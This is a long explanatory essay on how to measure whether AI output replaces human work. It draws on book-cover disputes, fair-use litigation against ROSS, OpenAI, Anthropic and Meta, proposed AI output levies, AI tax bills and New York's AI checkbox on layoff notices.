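# Measuring how far AI output substitutes for human work, as a basis for law and policy

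## What substitution means and what a legal trigger needs

In economics, substitution is the use of one product or input in place of another. Generative AI systems now produce text, images, music, software and many kinds of office work that companies used to buy from people. Lawmakers and campaigners have responded with rules and proposals that make a legal duty depend on how far AI has replaced human work. For example, a company might owe money to creators, or notice to workers, once AI output takes the place of human work. Applying such a rule requires evidence that this has happened. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers all have relevant methods, but the methods measure different things, so a result that answers one question about substitution may not answer another.

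### Four questions about a book cover

A publisher used to commission an illustrator for the cover of each novel. Now an employee types a description into an image generator and the publisher prints the result. In everyday speech, AI has substituted for the illustrator. A court or a tax authority would have to take the case apart:

- Could the generated image do the job that the commissioned one did?
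- Do publishers choose it instead?
- Do illustrators earn less, or lose work, as a result?
- Is a particular company responsible?

Functional substitutability is the degree to which an AI output would serve the same purpose, acceptably, for the person who would otherwise have paid for human work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) contains a scoring rubric that can be used to measure it. The rater splits a task into subtasks and decides for each, yes or no, whether AI could finish it to the standard that a supervisor, client or regulator would accept from a competent human worker. A subtask can still pass if a human needs to check the result quickly at the end, but not if the result needs substantial revision. The score is the share of working time that the passing subtasks take up. For example, suppose an illustrator spends twenty hours on a cover. If AI could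 deliver the sketches and finished art, which take sixteen hours, ready to use, but could not handle the four hours of discussions with the editor, the task scores 80 per cent.

The rubric works best where everyone applies roughly the same standard, and people may not do so for book covers. In 2025 the trust that runs New Zealand's main book awards ruled out two Quentin Wilson Publishing titles because a design studio had used AI on the covers, according to The Spinoff's *How two AI book covers forced the publishing industry to reckon* (2025). The publisher had accepted both covers, but booksellers alerted the trust to them. Stephanie Johnson, who wrote one of the books, worried that shops would refuse to stock it.

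Buyers may also reject output that would serve them well enough, or accept output that serves them badly because it is so cheap. Competition authorities have long dealt with this difference between what could replace a product and what does. In its notice on market definition, the European Commission warns that two products with the same intended use may still not be substitutes. It has treated bananas as a separate market from other fresh fruit, but it has put trains and planes between Brussels and London in one market because the evidence indicated that they competed. The Commission mainly asks whether customers would switch if the terms of one offer got worse.

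Publishers may have many reasons not to switch to AI. One cover designer told The Spinoff that a major UK publisher bans AI at every stage of a book's production. More generally, Manning notes in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that the cost of retraining staff, reorganising work or buying equipment can delay adoption of a tool that clearly works. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) models this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. If a task carries serious legal or reputational risk, the model caps its automation score at 0.3, even if AI is fully capable of the work. The cap is an assumption, not an observed limit, but it captures why a firm might let AI draft a binding contract and still pay a lawyer to take responsibility for it.

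It can also be hard to tell who is choosing. In medicine, as the European Commission notes, the patient takes the drug, the doctor chooses it and an insurer usually pays. Decisions about book covers are similarly divided. Quentin Wilson assumed that the studio would use AI and did not mention it to his authors, neither of whom had any contact with the designer.

Even if publishers choose generated covers, illustrators are displaced only if they lose sales, pay or jobs because buyers used AI output instead, and this depends on what the buyers would otherwise have done. When Bloomsbury put an AI-generated wolf on a novel by Sarah J. Maas, critics said that it had deprived an illustrator of well-paid work. The Bookseller's *Beyond the binary* points out that a near-identical wolf, credited to a human, might have been available from Shutterstock, a stock image library that publishers already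 rely on heavily. If Bloomsbury would have used that image instead, no illustrator lost a commission. A stock contributor may have lost a licence fee, which is probably a much smaller loss.

Responsibility is even harder to establish. In 2022 readers criticised Tor Books over the cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise*, which included an image made with the generator Midjourney and posted to Shutterstock. Tor replied that it had licensed the image from a reputable stock house without knowing that AI might have made it (Publishers Weekly, *Tor Books Imprint Bramble Criticized for Use of AI-Generated Art*, 2024). If an illustrator lost a fee as a result, at least four parties could be responsible: the developer of the generator, the person who uploaded the image, the library that licensed it and the publisher that printed it. A lawsuit by one illustrator against one company would have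 to address which of them was responsible, though a general levy on AI developers could ignore the question.

### Substitutes, complements and the unit of measurement

A substitute is a product or input that buyers use in place of another, so that when one gets cheaper or better, demand for the other falls. A complement is a product or input whose wider use raises demand for another. The same AI tool can be both. Suppose the publisher used to release thirty novels a year, all with commissioned covers, and cheap AI images lead it to release forty, fifteen with commissioned covers and twenty-five with generated ones. The tool has been a substitute for the work of illustrators, who lost fifteen commissions, and a complement to the work of editors and typesetters, who have ten more books to work on. Counting AI covers would overstate the illustrators' loss as twenty-five, because ten of those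 covers are for books that would not otherwise exist.

Even within one trade, it can be uncertain whether AI will raise or lower earnings. Manning gives the example of copy editors whom AI makes more productive. They might earn more by taking on more assignments, or less because the extra supply drives down the fee for each one. If the fee fell by 30 per cent, a copy editor would need about 43 per cent more assignments to earn the same as before. Whether clients would offer that many depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which tests of what AI can do don't measure.

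The main units for measuring substitution are the output (one image against another), the task (producing cover art), the job (an illustrator's whole livelihood, or an in-house designer's post) and the market (everything publishers spend on covers, or everyone who makes a living from them). A finding about one unit does not automatically hold for the others. Manning observes that jobs are webs of interrelated tasks and personal dealings, so AI that can perform most of the listed tasks may still be unable to replace the worker. Technology can also displace workers without performing their tasks. Digital cameras made the darkroom worker's tasks unnecessary, and a study of whether a camera could develop film would have missed this.

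*AI and the Economy* (2026) separates the jobs that existing firms cut when they adopt AI from the jobs that arise in new firms, occupations and industries. The total effect on employment depends on which is larger. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), firms that adopted advanced technologies often told the US Census Bureau that they did so to take over tasks previously done by workers, but reported a limited or ambiguous effect on how many people they employed. Those answers cover 2016 to 2018, before generative AI, so they are weak evidence about its effects, but they show that a firm can truthfully report both that technology replaced workers in some tasks and that its headcount changed little.

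Drawing the edge of a market also involves judgement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the federal merger guidelines, sets the outer boundary by "reasonable interchangeability of use or the cross-elasticity of demand", which covers both what a product can do and how buyers respond when prices change. The guidelines accept that there can be many proper places to draw the line. This is workable in merger control because defining the market is only an intermediate step, after which officials still have to assess the harm to competition. A duty that took effect at a fixed market share would depend far more on where the boundary was drawn. Suppose that of a thousand covers, 200 are generated by AI, 300 are commissioned and 500 are made from stock images. AI has 20 per cent of the market if stock images are included and 40 per cent if they are not, so the definition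 would decide whether a duty set at 25 per cent applied.

### Duties that could depend on the answer

AI companies might have to pay creators, either through a levy or because a court rejects their defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying but counts harm to the original's market against the copier. Employers might have to give notice of job cuts related to AI. According to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*, New York's governor proposed in 2025 that employers tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was the cause. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests reporting requirements once AI-related workforce cuts pass a set size. Governments might owe workers support. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically when disruption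 from AI exceeds defined thresholds. Firms might also owe a tax. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill to help workers through job transitions, would avoid part of the measurement problem by tying its funding to AI infrastructure and leaving AI use untaxed.

### Six standards for a trigger

A trigger is a measured fact that, once established, brings a legal duty into force, and a threshold is the value of the measure at which the duty begins. Insurers have used triggers for years in parametric insurance. Wharton's *Parametric Insurance for Disasters* (2020) explains that the payout depends on an objective measure of the event, such as wind speed or river height, and not on the damage to the policyholder's property. Legislators have a less encouraging precedent in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that from 1962 supported workers who lost their jobs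 because of imports. Its officials had to decide why each group of workers had lost their jobs, and an AI displacement law would require a similar judgement.

A measure that is to carry a legal duty should meet six standards.

- It measures the right thing. A scheme to compensate illustrators for lost commissions should not run on a count of AI covers, since some of those books would have used a stock photograph.
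- Repeat measurements agree. Some trade assistance investigators were much more likely than their colleagues to approve petitions from the same industry, so a worker's aid depended partly on who handled the file.
- It is timely. The Census Bureau was still publishing its 2020 figures on businesses without employees, the category that takes in many freelancers, in the summer of 2023.
- It attributes the effect to a cause. Under the U.S. Code's *Group eligibility requirements* for trade assistance, one route to aid requires that imports "contributed importantly" to the job losses.
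- It is affordable. A national government can survey 300,000 firms a year, but an illustrator with one lost fee to recover cannot pay for a market study.
- It is hard to manipulate. Employers fill in New York's AI checkbox themselves, and would have good reason to leave it blank if a payment followed from ticking it.

Most of these have a counterpart in older practice. Insee's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* includes relevance, reliability, timeliness and cost effectiveness among its principles for official statistics. Financial Protection Forum's *Parametric Insurance for Disaster Response* sets out the requirement that neither the insured nor the insurer be able to influence the trigger. Attribution is the exception, because statisticians can publish an employment figure without explaining it, and a parametric insurer pays when the river passes a set level, whether or not the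 policyholder's cellar flooded. This leaves policyholders with basis risk, the chance that the payout doesn't match the actual loss. A similar AI trigger, based for instance on the share of publishers that use image generators, would be quick and cheap to run, but it would pay some illustrators who had lost nothing and miss others who had lost a great deal.

Trade Adjustment Assistance shows the problems with the opposite choice. Workers at first had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and officials approved none of the first 26 applications, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Congress loosened the test in 1974, and the programme certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate was 81 per cent in 1980 but below 15 per cent in the next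 two years, when the Reagan administration took a harder line. Some of that drop could reflect weaker petitions. The differences between investigators handling the same industry are better evidence that the test gave investigators a lot of discretion.

Proof also took time. A petition took 61 days on average, according to a critique quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. That was counted from filing, which might come after the plant had closed. Equitable Growth reports that workers who got help often waited months or years after their layoff. Many others never got help. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that up to 2 million jobs were lost to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s, while the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006.

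Equitable Growth therefore raises the possibility of ignoring what caused a job loss for most purposes. Governments would give much better support to everyone who loses a job, with extra help for those whom AI harms in particular ways. This seems reasonable for a legislature that wants to help workers. It does little for an illustrator who wants payment from an AI company, since her claim depends on AI having caused her loss.

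## Substitution in copyright cases and proposed levies

An illustrator who sues an AI company in the United States for copying her work will probably have to overcome the defence of fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of it the defendant took, and whether the use harms the work's value or its potential market. Substitution matters mainly to the fourth factor. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court held that the only harm that counts under this factor is market substitution. If a savage parody makes people stop buying the original song, the songwriter has no legal complaint about the lost sales, because the parody did not take the song's place.

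The fourth factor has no numerical threshold. Google's book search shows readers short snippets of scanned books, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that authors would sometimes lose sales as a result. The court still found fair use, because it required a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market. The defendant must prove fair use, but the same court has since required copyright owners to at least identify a market that the copying harmed. When neither side has good data, the outcome can depend on how a judge divides this burden.

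### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo posed a legal question and included four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters graded from great to irrelevant. The drafters took thousands of the questions from headnotes. After training on the memos, the engine answered lawyers' questions with quotations from opinions and never displayed headnotes.

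In 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, left fair use to a jury. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) changed his mind and ruled against ROSS on fair use without a trial. He found that ROSS had meant to build a market substitute for Westlaw and had also harmed a potential market for legal AI training data. ROSS had the burden of showing otherwise and, in his view, had not met it. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) objects that Bibas barely explained how this copying differed from the copying behind plagiarism detectors and book search, which courts had allowed.

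On appeal, the parties disagreed about which product ROSS's service might have substituted for. Thomson Reuters (2025) argued that ROSS had created a substitute for Westlaw as a whole and had damaged the markets for training material and for licences to Westlaw content. ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, replied that the copyrighted work was the headnote and that nobody buys a single headnote. The Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026) shows that the judges were not receptive. When one asked whether ROSS was a direct competitor of Westlaw, Davies answered, "It's a direct competitor, and that's great." He also agreed that the two services were "at some level" the same to a lawyer looking for a case.

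The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* in September 2026. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case in which ROSS had "aspired to be a direct competitor". ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

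An economist would want to know how many firms switched to ROSS, what they had been paying, and whether they would have left Thomson Reuters anyway. The last point matters most because the legal question is about the effect of the copying, and ROSS might have won the same customers without it. At the hearing, Judge Montgomery-Reeves asked Davies whether ROSS could have written its questions directly from the opinions, and he said that it could. His answer weakened ROSS's justification for copying. It also suggests that Thomson Reuters may have lost fewer customers because of the copying than because of ROSS's presence in the market. ROSS lost the case without anyone needing to separate these two effects.

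Five months earlier, the same court had reached the opposite conclusion about UpCodes, a website that republishes building standards which governments have written into law. Although UpCodes had copied the standards word for word, the court thought its use was probably fair. In a letter to the court, Thomson Reuters (2026) stressed that UpCodes had served a different purpose from the original and that there was little evidence of market harm. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the result to the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market. The cases differ in other ways, but the amount of text that users could read was clearly not decisive, since UpCodes showed its users whole standards and ROSS showed its users no headnotes.

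### Chat logs and sales figures in the OpenAI case

Showing that a chatbot substitutes for a novel is harder. Two federal judges in San Francisco considered the question in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. In the Meta case, the authors' experts could get the company's models to repeat no more than 50 words from any of the books. Anthropic still faced claims for downloading pirated copies to build a general library. It settled them for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and authors did not have to prove lost sales to be paid.

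A larger body of evidence is now before a court in New York, which is hearing lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI. The authors' case concerns 212 books, and the plaintiffs include John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. They say that ChatGPT competes with their books by producing summaries and outlines for sequels, and that people can use OpenAI's models to generate whole new books, which displace theirs. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the company's case for winning without a trial, so its description of the evidence is partisan.

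OpenAI measures substitution mainly by how often ChatGPT repeats text from the 212 books. Its expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 that contained verbatim or nearly verbatim passages from the books. Twelve of the passages were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The plaintiffs searched a partly overlapping sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 matches.

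OpenAI gives its expert's result as a rate of 0.00007 per cent, but most of the conversations in the sample presumably had nothing to do with novels. The count is more informative, since 14 short passages cannot have replaced many books. However, the search could only find copying, so it would miss a reader who asked ChatGPT for a fantasy story and read that instead of buying one of Martin's novels.

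The plaintiffs' expert also tried to force the models to repeat the books. He entered more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which gave the model a passage and told it to continue word for word. About 0.53 per cent of the attempts worked. The longest result was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 per cent of the novel. OpenAI points out that this passage appears in the Kindle sample. The experiment is good evidence that the models retained some text but weak evidence of substitution, because anyone who wanted to read the novel would find it much easier to buy a copy.

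OpenAI similarly finds it implausible that someone who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a short plot summary. Wikipedia and Goodreads already offer such summaries for free. The argument is convincing for fiction. A reader who wants one fact from a history book might well ask ChatGPT instead of buying the book, but copyright does not protect facts, and the court in the Google case held that this kind of lost sale does not count.

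OpenAI's economic expert, Gregory Leonard, looked for lost sales directly. He found no systematic fall in the sales trend of the authors' books after OpenAI launched its products, and no statistically significant effect on the prices of the books he could analyse. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference in sales. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs criticised this work but produced no empirical analysis of their own.

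The comparison with a control group is a reasonable test of whether ChatGPT replaces the particular books in its training data, but a poor test of whether AI-written books draw readers away from human authors in general. If AI-written thrillers took 10 per cent of the sales of every human thriller, thrillers in both the training data and the control group would lose 10 per cent, and the comparison would show no difference. Leonard's analysis of sales trends could detect such a fall, but only if he had a good estimate of what sales would have been without AI.

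He also left out some books because they sold too few copies. Small numbers make for noisy estimates, but this removes the titles that are probably most exposed. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought AI-generated books were unlikely to take many sales from famous authors, whose readers want books by them specifically, but found it easier to imagine them crowding out lesser-known writers. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over OpenAI's use of books include bestselling authors, and the case covers models no later than GPT-4o mini. Even if OpenAI is right that these plaintiffs have lost nothing, that would tell us little about an unknown romance novelist competing with the models of 2026.

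News publishers face a different kind of substitution. The New York Times, whose suit is part of the same consolidated litigation, alleges that people read a chatbot's answer instead of visiting the newspaper's website, so it loses subscriptions, advertising and commission on the products it recommends. A fall in visits would be relevant evidence but not enough, because readers may have moved to social media or a rival newspaper, and some may have asked the chatbot only for facts, which copyright does not protect. To measure the harm that copyright law recognises, the newspaper would have to isolate the visits it lost because the chatbot supplied its protected writing.

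### The dispute over dilution

Market dilution is the theory that a large volume of competing AI works can harm the market for human works even if no single output copies any of them. It is the most contested argument under the fourth fair use factor, but also the most promising for authors, because it does not depend on finding their sentences in chat logs.

The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a report of May 2025. It acknowledged that the question was new but noted that the statute is broad, with courts considering any effect on the potential market. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances that the AI trained on. Record companies have a similar worry about streaming, where services typically divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so every play of an AI track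 leaves less for human musicians.

The two San Francisco judges disagreed about this argument. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, assumed that training would lead to an "explosion" of competing works but held that this made no difference. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a school does not enable one person to produce countless competing books with hardly any time or effort. He thought that dilution could often decide the fourth factor in the authors' favour, but he ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

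OpenAI, following Alsup, argues that copyright protects an author's expression, so lost sales count only if the competing work reproduces that expression. It adds that people have always read books and then written competing ones, and that authors have no claim against them for doing so. It relies on earlier cases in which courts refused to count sales lost to legitimate competitors against fair use, including one about software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. It also cites a leading copyright treatise that calls the dilution theory "nuts". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise regards dilution as ordinary competition from new works, which copyright has never prevented.

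The disagreement is partly about what "substitute" means. To an economist, an AI-written romance novel that someone buys instead of a human-written one is a substitute, whether or not it copies any text. On OpenAI's reading of the law, it is a substitute only if it gives readers the original's expression. A study proving that AI novels had halved human novelists' income would win the case under Chhabria's approach but be irrelevant under Alsup's.

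The ROSS ruling helps authors somewhat, because ROSS lost even though its answers did not infringe anyone's copyright. Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) reports that, since the trial ruling, courts had differed on whether competition matters when an AI's answers do not infringe. OpenAI filed its motion 25 days before the appeal court decided. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, treats the decision as a warning to other AI companies. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, criticises it as a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), so writers are not all on one side.

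The decision is probably a weaker precedent for novelists than the Copyright Alliance hopes. ROSS copied Westlaw to build a competing product, which it sold to Westlaw's customers for the same purpose. A general chatbot has many uses unrelated to fiction. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

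Even if judges accept the theory, authors will have to show that their losses result from the copying and not from AI in general. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies a year to 8,000 as AI novels appear. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have reduced her sales by 1,500 anyway, the unlicensed copying caused only 500 of the 2,000 lost sales. Nobody can observe that alternative model's effect in sales data. Researchers could try to build one and compare its novels with those of the original, but this would be expensive, and they would still have to guess how readers would respond.

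The size of the effect also depends on whose copying the court considers. OpenAI calls any one book an infinitesimal part of its training data, and removing a single novel would probably change the model's output very little, though removing every novel might change it a great deal. Each author could therefore fail to prove harm even if authors as a group suffered a large loss. Courts can partly address this by asking what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, as *Campbell* allows. OpenAI answers that if its own use causes no significant harm, similar uses by others would not either. That holds for the repetition of passages, but not necessarily for dilution, where the harm comes from the total volume of new books.

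### Lost licence fees

Some copyright owners try to avoid the question of lost readers by claiming the licence fee that an AI company should have paid. Bibas accepted a version of this argument when he found that ROSS had harmed a potential market for training data. Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own search tool, which made such a market more plausible.

The standard objection to claims for lost licence fees is that they are circular. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the user needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. Davies made this point for ROSS, warning that any copyright owner could respond to a new use by saying that it would have made the same use itself. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected such claims in the book cases. The New York court will apply a test that recognises licensing markets if they are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be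 developed". OpenAI expects the authors to cite its own licensing deals, but maintains that these do not change the analysis, because nobody can become entitled to fees by starting to charge for a fair use.

OpenAI also argues that negotiating over any one book would cost far more than that book adds, because it trains models on up to tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). If this is right, it counts against individual licences but does not rule out a collective payment.

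### Levies on AI output

The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed that providers of generative AI should pay a levy if their systems can produce literary and artistic work that might replace human work. Collecting societies, which manage rights on behalf of many creators, would receive the money and spend it on supporting human authors and artists. Senftleben prefers a charge on output to a charge on training, partly because companies could avoid a training charge by training their models in another country.

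The levy depends on functional substitutability. A regulator would ask whether an image generator can produce covers that a publisher could use, and would not have to find an illustrator who had lost a commission. Current generators clearly can produce such covers. The levy would also avoid the dispute over dilution, because the legislature would already have decided that creators should be compensated for competition from AI. Critics who regard that competition as ordinary would presumably object to the levy too.

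Officials would need measurement again when they set the rate. Suppose a company earns €100 million from a chatbot and people use it 5 per cent of the time to produce the kinds of text and images that creators sell. A 3 per cent levy on all of the revenue would raise €3 million, while the same rate on the creative share would raise €150,000. The smaller amount is easier to justify as compensation, but to collect it officials would need reliable records of how people use the chatbot, which the company holds.

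Europe has dealt with a similar problem for decades. EU law allows member states to let people copy music, films and other works for private use, as long as rightsholders receive fair compensation. Most states that allow this charge a levy on products such as blank discs, phones or hard drives. In *Padawan* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that the compensation must reflect the harm that private copying causes to authors. Governments do not need to prove that a particular buyer copied anything, since they may presume that private individuals use the copying functions of their devices. But they may not charge the levy indiscriminately, including on equipment that businesses buy for purposes other than private copying.

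German law ties the payment to how much people use each type of device for permitted copying. Officials and collecting societies establish this through surveys, which can measure it fairly well. Estimating the harm from the number of copies also requires an assumption about what people would have bought. Suppose a survey implies that people made 40 million private copies in a year and that each lost sale would have earned rightsholders €1. The harm is €4 million if one copy in ten replaced a sale, and €8 million if one in five did. People may not know what they would have done, and those who dislike the levy have a reason to say they would have bought nothing.

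In 2014 the British government legalised private copying without compensation, reasoning that it would cause rightsholders little or no harm because sellers had already allowed for copying in their prices. Music industry groups sued, and in 2015 the High Court quashed the rule because the government's evidence did not justify its conclusion. The judge could decide this without an exact estimate of lost sales, because the question was whether the government had adequate support for its claim that they were close to zero.

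An AI levy would be harder to calibrate than a private copying levy. Someone who copies an album knows which album it was, so a survey can help divide the money among musicians, but someone who generates a picture of a wolf usually cannot name the illustrator or stock photographer who would otherwise have been paid. This is a good reason to fund creators collectively, as Senftleben proposes, though an illustrator who lost half her work might then get no more than one who lost none. A survey of publishers would work better than a survey of the public, because publishers keep records of what they commission and could report how this changed after they began to use AI.

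Some governments have considered payments that don't require proof of substitution. In December 2025 an Indian government working paper proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train AI on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. Once a developer began to earn money from its system, it would pay royalties to a central body, which would distribute them to rightsholders. Officials would need to know the developer's revenue, but not whether anyone had used its output in place of human work.

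The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would require developers to pay for using protected works, with the amount depending partly on the developer's size and how far its output competes with the originals. Substitution would therefore affect only the size of the payment, and an error in measuring it would make the payment somewhat too high or too low. In an American fair use case, the same error could decide whether the authors receive anything.

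## Substitution as a trigger in employment and tax law

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which is similar in structure to Brazil's bill but concerns jobs. It would tax large AI companies, raise the rate when unemployment rises, and spend the money on creating jobs. Other laws and bills rely on employers to report when AI has led them to cut staff. Most of these measures require someone to supply a number, but that number is often a poor measure of substitution.

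### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The bill would impose an annual tax on companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots), sell access to them or modify them. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, each company would pay the larger of two amounts. The first is the market value of the tokens its models process, multiplied by a token percentage. The second is what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies, multiplied by a transaction percentage. The token percentage is 2 and the transaction percentage is 3 while the U-4 unemployment rate is 5.0 per cent or lower, and both rise when U-4 goes above that. Unlike the headline unemployment rate, U-4 also counts people who want a job but have given up looking because they think there is none for them.

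Suppose a company processes tokens worth $1 billion and receives $1.2 billion from customers. The token calculation gives $20 million and the transaction calculation gives $36 million, so the company pays the larger amount. At these rates, the token calculation determines the tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers pay, which could happen if the company gives much of its service away. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar explained that the double calculation was meant to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. A few months earlier, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) had suggested measuring computing power alongside tokens for the same reason.

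This part of the tax doesn't depend on substitution. A hospital whose doctors use a chatbot to check drug interactions would generate as much tax per dollar spent as a firm that has replaced its support staff. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that one co-sponsor, Sara Jacobs, said the bill would tax uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts". That is only loosely true of the main tax, whose rate goes up for everyone when more people are out of work.

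Casar argues for taxing AI directly on the grounds that AI use would grow as unemployment grows. That may happen, but research on earlier AI gives reason not to assume it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) describes a case in which the mix of jobs shifted away from those where AI could substitute for more tasks, but growing firms still employed more people overall, even in those jobs. Today's systems can do far more, so the finding may not apply to them.

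The tax rate would rise after job losses from any cause, including a banking crisis, although Casar says that the tax "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss".

Substitution does matter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because there may be no seller to tax. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company deploying such a model would pay instead if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs". A publisher that downloads an image generator and stops commissioning covers might therefore owe tax. If "workforce costs" means only payroll, though, it would owe nothing, because its illustrators were freelancers. If the publisher paid for a commercial generator instead, the vendor would owe the tax whether or not the generator replaced illustrators.

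The sponsors' summary gives no test for deciding when a company has used a model to cut workforce costs. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments. It could compare payrolls before and after a company adopts a model, but it would have to adjust for everything else that changed. Suppose a call centre's wage bill falls from $10 million to $8 million in the year after it installs an open-weight model, while the number of calls falls by 10 per cent. If wages normally move in line with calls, the drop in calls accounts for $1 million of the savings, and the model accounts for at most the other $1 million. Internal documents might be better evidence. A business plan that justifies the model by the wages it will save would be hard to explain away, just as the hopes of ROSS's executives counted against ROSS in court. The Treasury would still have to decide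 whether a company owes tax if it planned to save wages but ended up hiring more people.

### Other taxes on automation

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists only four taxes that would fall on employers for automating: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. The others are mostly general tax reforms or charges on data centres, chips, data and AI companies.

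Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* describes a robot tax as a tax on companies that deploy machines or software to replace workers. Officials would have to identify both the technology and the workers it replaced. A tax on all layoffs, whatever the reason, could be based on a simple count. If the tax covered only layoffs caused by AI, officials would need the same evidence as for a robot tax.

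Some proposals would charge for something much easier to measure than substitution. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would tax the electricity that large data centres use at one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Officials would need only a meter reading, but the tax would apply at the same rate to a chatbot that replaced a copywriter and a server that stores family photographs. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a fund for workers (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Benefiting from AI is also different from replacing workers with it, because a company can profit from AI by selling more with the same staff.

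One of the main reasons to tax AI is its effect on public revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, as Ramzanali points out, so the government loses money if income shifts from wages to profits. It can track that shift in national income statistics without finding out why any particular person lost a job. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution think a specific AI tax would do much less than its supporters hope, and would rather change how the government taxes capital in general. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy also favours broad reform. If revenue is the goal, the argument for broad reform seems better, since a general tax on profits would tax the gains from automation without anyone having to identify them.

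### Layoff notices

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and several states have their own versions. In March 2025 New York began requiring employers to indicate in their notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, to name the technology. This was the first test of whether such notices could also measure substitution.

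After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still found no notice that cited AI in December. If technology had contributed to the layoffs at one company in fifty, and every such company had ticked the box, the chance of seeing no ticks among 160 companies would be about 4 per cent. So either technology was a factor in very few of these layoffs, or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it. The second explanation seems more likely, because employers across the country cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers lack clear guidance on what counts and on whether they must answer.

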